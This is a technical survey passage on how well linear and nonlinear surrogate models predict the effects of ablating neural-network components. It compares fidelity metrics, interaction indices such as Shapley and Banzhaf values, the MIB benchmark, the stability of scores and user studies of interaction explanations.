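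## How well each surrogate predicts unseen ablations

Planned ablations can confirm a few interactions, but judging a whole surrogate requires comparing its predictions with the network's actual outputs on many ablations not used to fit it. The studies described so far measured this fidelity differently, so a score of 0.65 in one may indicate a better or worse surrogate than 0.65 in another.

### Correlation and R²

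Suppose a researcher runs a set of held-out ablations. Let *f* stand for the real outputs, *g* for the surrogate's predictions, and a bar for an average. The Pearson correlation is

*r* = Σ(*f* − *f̄*)(*g* − *ḡ*) / √(Σ(*f* − *f̄*)² · Σ(*g* − *ḡ*)²)

The other common measure is

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*f* − *g*)² / Σ(*f* − *f̄*)²

The correlation doesn't change if every prediction is off by the same amount or the same positive factor. *R*² compares the surrogate's squared error with the squared error from always predicting the average output. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as the average, and negative for worse ones.

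For example, suppose five ablations lower the margin by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a surrogate predicts drops of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, half the real size of each. The correlation is 1. But the squared errors add up to 13.75, while the squared distances from the average drop of 3 add up to 10. *R*² is 1 − 1.375 = −0.375, which means that always guessing 3 would have been more accurate.

An identity connects the two measures. If *s*_f and *s*_g are the standard deviations of the outputs and predictions, then

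*R*² = *r*² − (*r* − *s*_g/*s*_f)² − ((*ḡ* − *f̄*)/*s*_f)²

The second term penalises predictions that vary too much or too little, and the third penalises a constant error. In the example, these terms subtract 0.25 and 1.125 from 1. *R*² therefore never exceeds *r*², and equals it only when no rescaling or shift would improve the predictions.

Correlation is enough to rank equal-sized sets of components. Predicting whether an ablation will turn a correct answer into a wrong one also requires the right scale, so *R*² is more relevant. Shah and colleagues had a practical reason to prefer correlation, because they set the constant to zero for all four baselines, which would have made *R*² very low even for scores that might rank ablations well. Butler and colleagues mention that SHAP, a popular method for scoring input features, had a negative *R*² in the earlier tests of SPEX.

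### How much of the error comes from interactions?

COAR's average correlation was 0.65 for ResNet-50 with 5% of the filters ablated and 0.74 for ResNet-18 with 10% ablated. After rescaling, its linear predictions therefore explain about 42% and 55% of the variance in the margin (the squares of these correlations). Leave-one-out's correlation on ResNet-50 was 0.34, so it explains only about 12%. These percentages are slight underestimates because the average of squared correlations is at least as large as the square of their average.

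It would be a mistake to credit the remaining 58% and 45% entirely to interactions. Some of it is estimation error, because a limited number of runs can't determine the slopes exactly. For ordinary least squares with *m* runs and *N* slopes, the expected error on new ablations is roughly

σ² · *m*/(*m* − *N*)

Here σ² is the error of the linear surrogate that would be fitted with unlimited data. The factor is 1.05 for ResNet-18, with 50,000 runs and 2,306 slopes, and 1.29 for ResNet-50, with 100,000 runs and 22,720 slopes.

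This gives a rough estimate of the linear limit. Set the variance of the margin to 1, and let *B* be the share that the best linear surrogate explains, so σ² = 1 − *B*. Noise in the fitted slopes adds *e* = (1 − *B*)·*N*/(*m* − *N*) to the variance of the predictions without making them more accurate. The squared correlation is then about

*r*² = *B*²/(*B* + *e*)

Solving for *B* gives 57% for ResNet-18 and 53% for ResNet-50, so interactions would account for the other 43% and 47% of the variance. That would be nearly all of the unexplained variance for ResNet-18, but only about four fifths of it for ResNet-50, with the rest due to too little data.

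One published result supports the estimate. When Shah and colleagues used only a fifth of the ResNet-18 data, the correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.65, close to the 0.63 that the formula predicts. The estimate is less reliable for ResNet-50. Fitting 22,720 slopes to 20,000 runs with plain least squares would be extremely noisy, yet COAR still beat leave-one-out, so the solver probably shrank the slopes. Shrinkage reduces estimation error, which would put ResNet-50's linear limit between 42% and 53%.

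A full learning curve, which plots held-out error as the surrogate is refit with more and more runs, would settle this without relying on a formula. Estimation error falls towards zero as the runs increase, so the curve flattens at the error of the best linear surrogate. With zero ablation, all the remaining error comes from interactions, because an on/off indicator can't have a nonlinear effect on its own. Resample ablation adds a third source of error, since the random replacement values change the output even when the same components are ablated. Repeating the same ablation with new replacements would measure that noise, which no surrogate based on the indicators can predict.

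Adding a product term for every pair to the regression would show how much of the remaining error comes from pairwise interactions. This is practical only with few components:

| Components | Coefficients with all pairs | Runs | Error relative to the best pairwise fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 convolution layers | 1,226 | 20,000 | 1.07 times |
| 96 attention heads | 4,657 | 5,000 | 15 times |
| 96 attention heads | 4,657 | 50,000 | 1.10 times |

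With the 5,000 runs that Butler and colleagues used for each group of heads, an unpenalised pairwise regression would probably predict worse than a linear one, even if the interactions between heads were large. A LASSO penalty would help if only a few pairs interact strongly.

### Scores across the main studies

The table brings together the main results. A dash marks a missing value, and the runs are those used to fit one surrogate.

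| Surrogate and network | What changes | Variables | Sampling | Runs | Metric | Linear score | Nonlinear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAR, ResNet-18 | filters | 2,306 | exactly 10% off | 50,000 | Pearson | 0.74 | – |
| COAR, ResNet-50 | filters | 22,720 | exactly 5% off | 100,000 | Pearson | 0.65 | – |
| COAR, GPT-2 | weight vectors | 64,512 | exactly 2.5% off | 200,000 | Pearson | 0.85 | – |
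| COAR, Phi-2 | groups of weight vectors | 55,552 | exactly 2.5% off | 100,000 | Pearson | 0.66 | – |
| KAN, image classifiers | components | – | – | – | – | – | better than linear, no figure |
| ProxySPEX, four datasets | words, sentences, image patches | 60–512 | each off with probability ½ | 2 to 8 times *n*·log₂*n* | *R*² | – | about 15–25% above linear |
| ProxySPEX, Llama-3.1-8B | attention heads | 96 | each off with probability ½ | 5,000 | – | – | – |
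| KAN, jet taggers | particle momenta | up to 32 particles | Gaussian noise | 50,000 | *R*² | – | medians 0.85–1.00 |
| Kernel, robot control | training tasks | 10 | – | – | Spearman | 0.76 | 0.80 |

No row gives numerical scores for both a linear and a nonlinear surrogate on the same held-out component ablations. Mammeri and Gagné come closest, with a preliminary claim that their KAN beat linear attribution. Butler and colleagues ablated components, but they compared the accuracy of the pruned models, not of the surrogates' predictions.

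The two surrogates within the ProxySPEX input row can be compared fairly, as can the two within the kernel row, because each pair used the same data and metric. These comparisons favor nonlinear surrogates for masked inputs and for training tasks. The four COAR rows share a method and a metric, so they roughly indicate which networks are easier to predict, although the ablation fractions and kinds of component differ.

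COAR's and ProxySPEX's scores are not directly comparable because COAR removes a small fraction of a whole network at a time, whereas ProxySPEX removes about half of its variables. A linear surrogate can do better or worse when half are removed, depending on whether the interactions are mostly redundant or serial. The two also use different metrics, and COAR's correlation of 0.65 is equivalent to an *R*² of at most about 0.42. The KAN scores for jets are even harder to compare because Laatu and colleagues give no linear score. With continuous noise, a nonlinear surrogate can also outperform a linear one by fitting a curved response to a single particle, so a higher score would not by itself show that particles interact.

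Relative improvements are also hard to interpret without the baseline score. If the gain for ProxySPEX is relative to LASSO's *R*², a 20% gain could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.60, which removes a fifth of the error, or from 0.80 to 0.96, which removes four fifths.

### Conditions for a fair test

A fair test would fit every surrogate to the same measurements, with the same components, ablation method, examples, output score and number of runs. Any tuning runs, such as the 5,000 perturbations that Laatu and colleagues used to choose among KAN configurations, should count towards the total.

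Each surrogate should also get a similar amount of tuning. Butler and colleagues tried 100 penalty strengths for LASSO and 18 combinations of settings for boosted trees, and chose among them by five-fold cross-validation. They also tried 18 combinations for neural networks, but capped each layer at *n*/4 units for *n* features, so a differently designed network might have done better. It would be unfair to compare a KAN with default settings to well-tuned trees, or an unpenalised linear fit to either.

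Held-out ablations should remove several different fractions of the components, such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, with a separate score for each. Pooling the fractions would make poor surrogates look good, because larger ablations usually do more damage. A surrogate that only counted the missing components would correlate well with the pooled outputs, even though it could not tell apart two ablations of the same size. With a thousand test ablations at each fraction, a correlation of 0.65 on a single image would have a standard error of about 0.02.

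COAR ablates the same number of components in every training example, which leaves the overall level of the slopes undetermined. Varying the fraction ablated would determine it and would also let flexible surrogates learn from both mild and severe ablations.

Surrogates also need to be accurate on non-random sets, because people use them to choose unusual sets. Butler and colleagues tested this on masked inputs by using each surrogate to pick the features whose removal should change the output most, then removing them. Removing the features chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by LASSO. A fair component test should include sets chosen this way. It should also include joint ablations of known redundant components, because random sampling at 5% rarely produces them.

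A surrogate that passes a linear score through a single learned curve, *g* = *h*(Σ *vᵢxᵢ*), seems a particularly useful control and takes little compute to fit. It can represent a margin that levels off as more components are ablated, but it has no terms for particular pairs of components. If it predicted as well as the trees or the KAN, most of their advantage over a linear surrogate would come from this general leveling off, and there would be less reason to trust their lists of interacting components.

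### Overfitting and extrapolation

A flexible surrogate can fit its training runs closely and still predict the effects of new ablations badly. Small ablation fractions make this worse because few runs ablate the same heads together. Among 5,000 runs that each ablate 5% of 96 heads, about 12 ablate any given pair and, on average, fewer than one ablates any given triple. If a tree isolates the runs where three particular heads are all off, it may base its prediction on a single run. If each run ablates half the heads instead, about 625 runs ablate any given triple.

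The number of candidate interactions also makes real ones hard to identify. For ResNet-50, 100,000 runs that each ablate 5% of the filters ablate each pair together about 250 times. With 258 million pairs, some that don't interact will have estimated interactions nearly six standard errors from zero by chance. A real interaction would need to be about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the linear surrogate's errors to be distinguishable from these. Many smaller interactions could together account for much of the variance the linear surrogate misses, even if no surrogate could identify any of them individually.

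Testing a surrogate on held-out ablations of the same size as the training ablations can reveal overfitting, but not poor extrapolation to other sizes. Suppose a surrogate using a radial kernel with *γ* = 0.1 is fitted to runs with 5 of 96 heads off, then used to predict the output with 48 off. The new set differs from every training set by at least 43 heads, so its similarity to each is at most e^(−4.3), or about 0.01. The prediction is therefore close to the surrogate's default value. If the researcher centred the outputs before fitting, that default is the average output with 5 heads off, even though half the heads are now off.

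Other surrogates fail in different ways. A KAN's output can go flat once its inputs leave the range of its splines. A linear surrogate continues in a straight line, so it misses saturation and can predict an impossibly large drop. Trees of limited depth add up terms for small groups of components, and the number of active terms grows quickly as more components are ablated. For example, 5 ablated heads contain 10 pairs, while 48 contain 1,128, so small errors in the pairwise terms can add up to a large total error. If every training run ablated something, predictions for the intact network are also extrapolations, which is a good reason to include the intact output in the test.

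### Zero ablation as a source of interactions

A more basic objection is that the interactions may come from the ablation itself. Setting components to zero pushes later activations out of their normal range, and a nonlinear surrogate might score higher because it models the effects of those abnormal activations.

Two components that carry no information can look redundant in this way. Suppose their outputs, *a*₁ and *a*₂, are both 2 on every input, and the score falls by max(0, 2 − *a*₁ − *a*₂). Zeroing either one leaves a total of 2, so the score doesn't change. Zeroing both lowers the score by 2, so their interaction is 2. Mean ablation replaces each output with its average, which is also 2, so it changes nothing and the interaction is zero. A surrogate fitted to zero-ablation data would correctly include an interaction under zeroing, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the components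 back each other up in processing the input.

Li and Janson (2024) found that the replacement value caused most of the loss from zeroing single components and changed which components seemed important. They compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matched prompt with different names. The rank correlation with importance under counterfactual ablation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation. They also report that the replacement value causes most of the measured loss in whole circuits, where many connections are ablated together. This makes it plausible that zeroing inflates interactions, but they compared total losses and didn't measure interactions separately.

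COAR was also more accurate when Shah and colleagues halved activations instead of zeroing weights. The halved networks' margins stayed highly correlated with those of the intact network even with 30% of the components affected. This fits the idea that extreme values create interactions, but halving would also make a linear surrogate more accurate if every interaction were genuine. Suppose the score drops by *t*₁ + *t*₂ + 2*t*₁*t*₂, where *t* is the fraction of each component removed. Halving cuts each single drop from 1 to 0.5 but cuts the interaction from 2 to 0.5. If each component is affected in 10% of the runs, the share of variance that a linear fit explains rises from 89% to 96%, although the function is the same.

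The newer results on GPT-2 small's backup heads are more directly relevant. These heads' interactions with the name movers were strong when ablation set outputs to zero, but several were close to zero when Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from a paired prompt instead. The replacement value may explain only part of this difference, because the studies also measured different things. Some interactions, including those between serial heads, persisted with the more natural replacements.

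The objection therefore seems partly right, but nobody has measured how much of a nonlinear surrogate's advantage comes from the damage caused by zeroing components. One could test this directly by ablating the same random sets with zeros, means and optimal constants, then fitting linear and nonlinear surrogates to each version. If the advantage shrank sharply with means and optimal constants, much of it would be due to zeroing. The optimal constants would need to be fitted on random joint ablations, since the best value for ablating a component alone may be a poor one when many others are ablated too.

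High fidelity can't answer this objection by itself, because a surrogate that includes interactions caused by zeroing will predict zero ablations better.

### What MIB tests

A public benchmark could provide the common conditions that these studies lack. The best-known candidate, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), has two tracks that span four tasks and five language models, but neither measures how well a surrogate predicts unseen ablations. The circuit localisation track tests whether a method can find the components, and the connections between them, that matter most for a task. The other track tests methods that look for a meaningful variable inside a vector of activations, which has little to do with ablation surrogates.

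*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. Entrants to the circuit track submit either an importance score for each component or several circuits of different sizes. The benchmark measures how faithfully each circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour and takes the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

MIB scores joint ablations, since testing a circuit means ablating everything outside it, but it doesn't test how well a surrogate predicts the output. A surrogate could get every margin wrong and still score well if the circuits it selects are good. One that accurately predicts the effects of random 5% ablations could still score badly, because keeping a small circuit means ablating most of the network. MIB is more like the pruning test on Llama than COAR's test.

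The submission format affects whether modeling interactions can help. Many circuit-finding tools patch each component on its own, rank the components by the results, and build circuits from the ranking. Zhang and Wang point out that such rankings ignore interactions, even though interactions affect the performance of the whole circuit. Submissions that give one importance score per component have the same limitation. Submitting a separate circuit for each size avoids it, because a surrogate with interactions can choose a different set of components each time. For example, if two heads are redundant, it can include only one in a small circuit and both in a larger one.

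Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and mask optimisation did best on circuit localisation. Mask optimisation adjusts which components to keep while ablating the rest, so it can account for joint effects without fitting a surrogate. In the later competition, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. These results suggest that noise in the scores is a serious practical problem, but they don't show how much ignoring interactions reduces accuracy. MIB's organisers could use its models and tasks to measure this if they also published the outputs for some random joint ablations, held back others, and scored predictions of those.

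## What a reader can learn and do with each explanation

A surrogate can accurately predict the effects of new ablations and still be too long or confusing for a person to use. For 96 attention heads, a linear surrogate gives 96 scores, which fit on a page. The same heads form 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples, each of which could have its own interaction. ResNet-50's 22,720 filters form about 258 million pairs and two trillion triples.

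### Shortening the list

An explanation with interactions is readable only if it can omit most of them. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 Fourier coefficients were enough for movie reviews of 256 to 512 words, which is fewer than one score per word. They don't report how many coefficients are enough for attention heads, whose interactions may be less sparse.

Converting the coefficients into Möbius terms could lengthen the list again. The coefficient of a five-member set can produce 32 terms, one for each subset, so 200 coefficients could become as many as 6,400 terms.

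Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, shorten explanations of input features by grouping features that interact strongly and giving each group one score. For the invented network in the first section, the groups would be A alone, with a drop of 2, and B with C, with a drop of 5. The number of possible groupings grows faster than exponentially with the number of features, so they use a statistical test to rule out most of them. Grouping works best when the interactions form separate clusters. If every head interacts a little with many others, no grouping is both short and accurate.

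Using coarser components also reduces the number of pairs to test. ResNet-50's 49 convolution layers form 1,176 pairs, while its 16 blocks form only 120. If two blocks interact, a researcher can split each into its three layers and test the nine pairs between them. This approach misses layer interactions between two blocks if they cancel each other out.

### One function, several scores

Even a perfect surrogate doesn't settle what score a component should get. Suppose that ablating three components lowers the output by

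*D* = *x*₃ + 4*x*₁*x*₂ + 6*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃

Ablating component 3 alone lowers the output by 1, ablating components 1 and 2 together lowers it by 4, and ablating all three lowers it by 11. The table gives four scores for each component, all computed from this function.

| Component | Möbius | Slope of linear fit, 5% ablated | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.215 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.215 | 3.5 | 4 |
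| 3 | 1 | 1.015 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.445 | 9.5 | 11 |

The Möbius value is the drop from ablating one component in the intact network. The Banzhaf value is the average drop from ablating it when each of the other components is independently off with probability one half. Ablating component 1 causes a drop of 0 if component 2 is on, 4 if only component 2 is off, and 10 if components 2 and 3 are both off. The four on/off combinations of components 2 and 3 are equally likely, so the Banzhaf value of component 1 is (0 + 0 + 4 + 10)/4 = 3.5.

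A component's Shapley value is the average drop caused by ablating it, taken over all orders in which the components can be ablated one at a time. Component 3 causes a drop of 7 if it comes last, which happens in two of the six orders, and a drop of 1 otherwise, so its Shapley value is (2·7 + 4·1)/6 = 3. Shapley values always add up to the total drop from ablating everything, as *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) states for input features, so a reader can use them to divide that drop among the components.

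Component 3 ranks first in the two columns that describe a nearly intact network and last in the other two. The Möbius value is the one to use for predicting what a single ablation would do now, but the Banzhaf value is more informative for someone who plans to prune half of the components.

The four columns are closely related. With independent ablations, the slope of the best linear fit approaches the Möbius value as the ablation fraction *a* approaches 0, and equals the Banzhaf value at *a* = 0.5. Its average over all fractions from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value. For component 1, the slope is 4*a* + 6*a*², which averages to 2 + 2 = 4. COAR's scores at a 5% ablation fraction therefore reflect a choice of which summary to estimate.

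None of these scores can reveal an interaction by itself. The additive function 4*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ has the same Shapley values as the function above but no interactions. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) makes the same point about input features. In its gradient-based method, a feature's ordinary score is the sum of its pairwise scores, including a score for the feature paired with itself. A reader can therefore calculate the ordinary scores from the pairwise scores, but not the reverse.

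Scores for pairs differ too.

| Set | Möbius | Banzhaf or Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor, pairs at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 6 | – |

The Möbius value of 4 is the interaction of components 1 and 2 when component 3 is on. Their interaction is 10 when component 3 is off. The Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices both average these two values to get 7, though the two indices usually differ in larger networks. The Shapley–Taylor index, when limited to pairs, splits the three-way term of 6 equally among the three pairs and leaves the single scores at their Möbius values, so the scores still add up to 11.

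*Faith-Shap* (2022) explains why there are so many interaction indices. For single features, a few reasonable requirements uniquely determine the Shapley value, but their natural extensions to interactions allow more than one index. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices also don't generally sum to the total effect. In the example, the Shapley values and interactions add up to 30, but ablating everything lowers the output by only 11, so it would be a mistake to predict an ablation's effect by adding such scores.

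Möbius terms also depend on the starting point. If a researcher starts with all three components ablated and restores them, the single terms become 10, 10 and 7, and the term for components 1 and 2 becomes −10. The Shapley and Banzhaf values of single components stay the same. The Möbius formula that Butler and colleagues give starts from the fully ablated network.

A researcher can switch between these summaries without further ablations. Butler and colleagues list conversions from Fourier coefficients to ten kinds of score. If *S* is the set of ablated components, component *i*'s Banzhaf value is 2*F*({*i*}). Its Shapley value is twice the sum of *F*(*T*)/|*T*| over all odd-sized sets *T* that contain *i*. For component 3, *F*({3}) = 1.25 and *F*({1, 2, 3}) = 0.75, so its Banzhaf value is 2.5 and its Shapley value is 2·(1.25 + 0.25) = 3, as in the first table.

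### Choosing components to ablate

COAR-Edit chooses components by sorting them by their linear scores. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) similarly builds circuits by ranking connections by the size of their estimated effects and keeping the top *k*.

Sorting can fail when components interact. Take the invented network again, but suppose that ablating A costs 3 instead of 2, so that

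*D* = 3*x*A + 5*x*B·*x*C

A reader wants to remove two components with as little damage as possible. A linear fit at *a* = 0.5 gives A a score of 3 and B and C scores of 2.5 each, so the reader removes B and C, which have the lowest scores. The fit predicts a drop of 3.75, but the real drop is 5. Removing A and B would have caused a drop of only 3.

For three components, a researcher can try every pair. But there are about 6 × 10²⁷ ways to keep 48 of 96 heads, so Butler and colleagues turn the search into an integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which the variables are whole numbers and every formula is linear. The steps are:

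1. Convert the Fourier coefficients into Möbius terms, so that the surrogate is a sum of products of on/off variables.
2. Replace each product with a new variable that is also 0 or 1.
3. Add constraints that force each new variable to be 1 exactly when all the components in its product are 1.
4. Fix the number of components to keep or remove, and let a solver find the best set.

In the example, the solver minimises 3*y*A + 5*y*BC subject to *y*BC ≤ *y*B, *y*BC ≤ *y*C, *y*B + *y*C ≤ 1 + *y*BC and *y*A + *y*B + *y*C = 2. Choosing B and C forces *y*BC to be 1, which gives an objective value of 5. The solver therefore picks A with either B or C, which gives 3.

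Integer programs can take exponential time to solve in the worst case. On the input-masking tasks, Butler and colleagues found that solving them took negligible time compared with running the language model and fitting the trees, because the surrogate had few terms. A surrogate with thousands of weak interactions could be much harder to optimise.

Solving the program exactly also doesn't make the surrogate accurate. A solver that searches trillions of sets will tend to find those for which the surrogate's predictions are too optimistic, so researchers should test the chosen set, and preferably several high-ranking alternatives, by ablating each one in the network. The modest pruning gains on Llama suggest that the better search is worth trying but may not change the results much.

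The next table compares the four surrogates for 96 heads and 5,000 runs. The KAN has the design that Laatu and colleagues used.

| Surrogate | What a reader can inspect | How to choose heads |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96 scores | sort |
| Boosted trees | a list of the largest Fourier coefficients | integer program |
| KAN | 1,672 curves, or a formula that approximates them | search using the KAN's predictions |
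| Kernel | 5,000 weights, one for each measured ablation | search using the kernel's predictions |

A kernel's weights describe past measurements, so they give a reader almost no direct information about heads. The reader can still compute interaction scores from finite differences of the kernel's predictions. With a KAN or a kernel, the reader can also search for a good set of heads by swapping heads in and out and keeping each swap that improves the predicted result, but this simple search may stop at a set that isn't the best.

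### Whether the scores are stable

No one seems to have published measurements of how much a component surrogate's scores change when a researcher repeats the ablations and refits the surrogate. A rough calculation from the previous section's estimates of the linear limit *B* and the slope noise *e* gives a correlation of about *B*/(*B* + *e*) between the slopes from two independent fits, which is 0.96 for ResNet-18 and 0.79 for ResNet-50.

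With a fifth of the ResNet-18 data, the estimated repeatability falls to 0.78, although the measured fidelity falls only slightly. Noise affects repeatability more than fidelity because repeatability compares two noisy sets of scores, while fidelity compares one noisy set with real outputs. Using fewer runs may therefore be a bigger problem for someone who reads individual scores than for someone who only needs predictions.

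Interactions are likely to be less stable than linear scores, because there are more of them to estimate from the same data. A cutoff makes the list of interactions even less stable, because coefficients near it can enter or leave the list at each refit. The formulas drawn from KANs can change when only the random seed changes. A researcher could check the stability of all these surrogates without running the network again, by refitting each one to many random resamples of the existing runs and reporting how often each interaction appears.

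The closest measurements come from research on circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched each connection in GPT-2 small on many prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When the effect was estimated with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

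Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times, each time using a refined form of attribution patching to select a circuit. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561 across three language models and three tasks. Two circuits with 100 connections each would have this overlap if they shared about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher overlap of 0.799. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 under resampling for calling a circuit stable.

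Changing the method could have a larger effect. In one test on a Llama model with a billion parameters, a circuit's overlap with the most typical circuit fell to 0.086. This low figure partly reflects the circuits' sizes. They had 10 and 28 connections, so their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that choosing zero, mean or resample ablation may change which circuit a method recovers.

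Some of this instability comes from the estimator. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method, CEAP, to reduce it. CEAP's circuits changed less under resampling than those from the usual gradient method and were about equally faithful. But a better estimator can't remove variation that exists because a component matters more for some prompts than for others. For surrogates fitted to single examples, these differences are part of the explanation. They become a problem when a researcher averages scores over a few examples and treats the average as a general fact about the network.

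The choice of summary may also matter. Research on valuing training data has compared how stable rankings are under noise or a change in the performance measure. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proves that, within a broad family that includes the Shapley value, Banzhaf rankings tolerate the most noise in the worst case. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) found Banzhaf rankings the most stable on almost every dataset it tested. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025), Banzhaf rankings were much more stable than Shapley rankings under one kind of change but about as unstable under two others. These results weakly support preferring Banzhaf values for components, but it matters more whether those values answer the reader's question.

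### How people cope with interactions

Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are "more difficult to parse than marginal alternatives" (single-feature scores) and say that better visualisation is needed. The few user studies, all on input features, support this view.

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) tested a visual tool with five machine-learning experts. The tool plots predictions against one feature, then redraws the curve as the user adds conditions, such as "on weekends" and "in winter". All five experts learned to read these curves, some with help. They all struggled with an optional view that split each change into a main effect and an interaction, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

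In *EUCA* (2021), a study of people without technical training, only a few participants could correctly read a heatmap of two interacting features. Participants wanted to choose the feature pairs themselves, and the study recommends that systems suggest pairs with significant interactions. Additive scores can also be difficult. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey, describes research in which non-experts found SHAP, which computes additive scores based on Shapley values, hard to understand.

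The experience with FINCH suggests presenting conditional effects instead of interaction scores. "Ablating B has no effect when C is on but lowers the output by 5 when C is off" is probably easier to understand than "B and C have an interaction of 5", and it carries the same information. Groups of four or five components have too many conditions for this to work well. *shapiq* (2024), which presents a software package for computing interactions, warns that displaying higher-order ones could overload users and lead them to misread explanations.

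These studies are small, and they used features with familiar meanings, such as age or body weight. An attention head has no such meaning until someone investigates it, but readers of component explanations will mostly be specialists. Nobody appears to have tested whether a list of component interactions helps specialists find a fault or predict a network's behaviour better than a list of single scores does.

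### Predictions and mechanisms

A more basic objection is that even a perfect surrogate predicts only what happens when B and C are off, not what either component computes. Suppose B responds to a cat's whiskers and C to its ears, and either is enough for the label "cat". In another network, both respond to whiskers. On a photograph that shows both features, every ablation could have the same effect in the two networks, so their surrogates would be identical. Covering the whiskers would reveal the difference, because only the first network would still recognise the cat.

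The objection is correct, and the developers of these methods mostly accept it. Shah and colleagues say they aim to study how all the components jointly influence predictions, not to interpret specific components. Butler and colleagues say that finding which combinations of inputs matter is a precursor to studying how a model computes with them.

A surrogate makes predictions that an experiment can refute, and it narrows the search for a mechanism. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, give an example with input words. They changed the trolley problem so that one answer was clearly right, but GPT-4o mini chose the right answer only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to individual occurrences of the word "trolley", but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect. SPEX found a strong interaction between two occurrences of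 "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero.

The interaction led to a successful intervention that the single scores had not revealed. A control that replaced four other words would have made the evidence stronger, since changing more of a prompt may disrupt the model's usual answer anyway. The result also doesn't explain why the words in the interaction caused the error, although it suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the dilemma.

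After confirming a surrogate's largest interactions through planned ablations, a researcher could study what the attention heads involved attend to and how they respond to altered inputs. How much a surrogate needs to explain depends on its use. Good predictions are enough for pruning a network, because the researcher can test the pruned network directly. Claiming that two heads compensate for each other when one is removed, or that a network will behave safely on new inputs, requires evidence about what the components compute.
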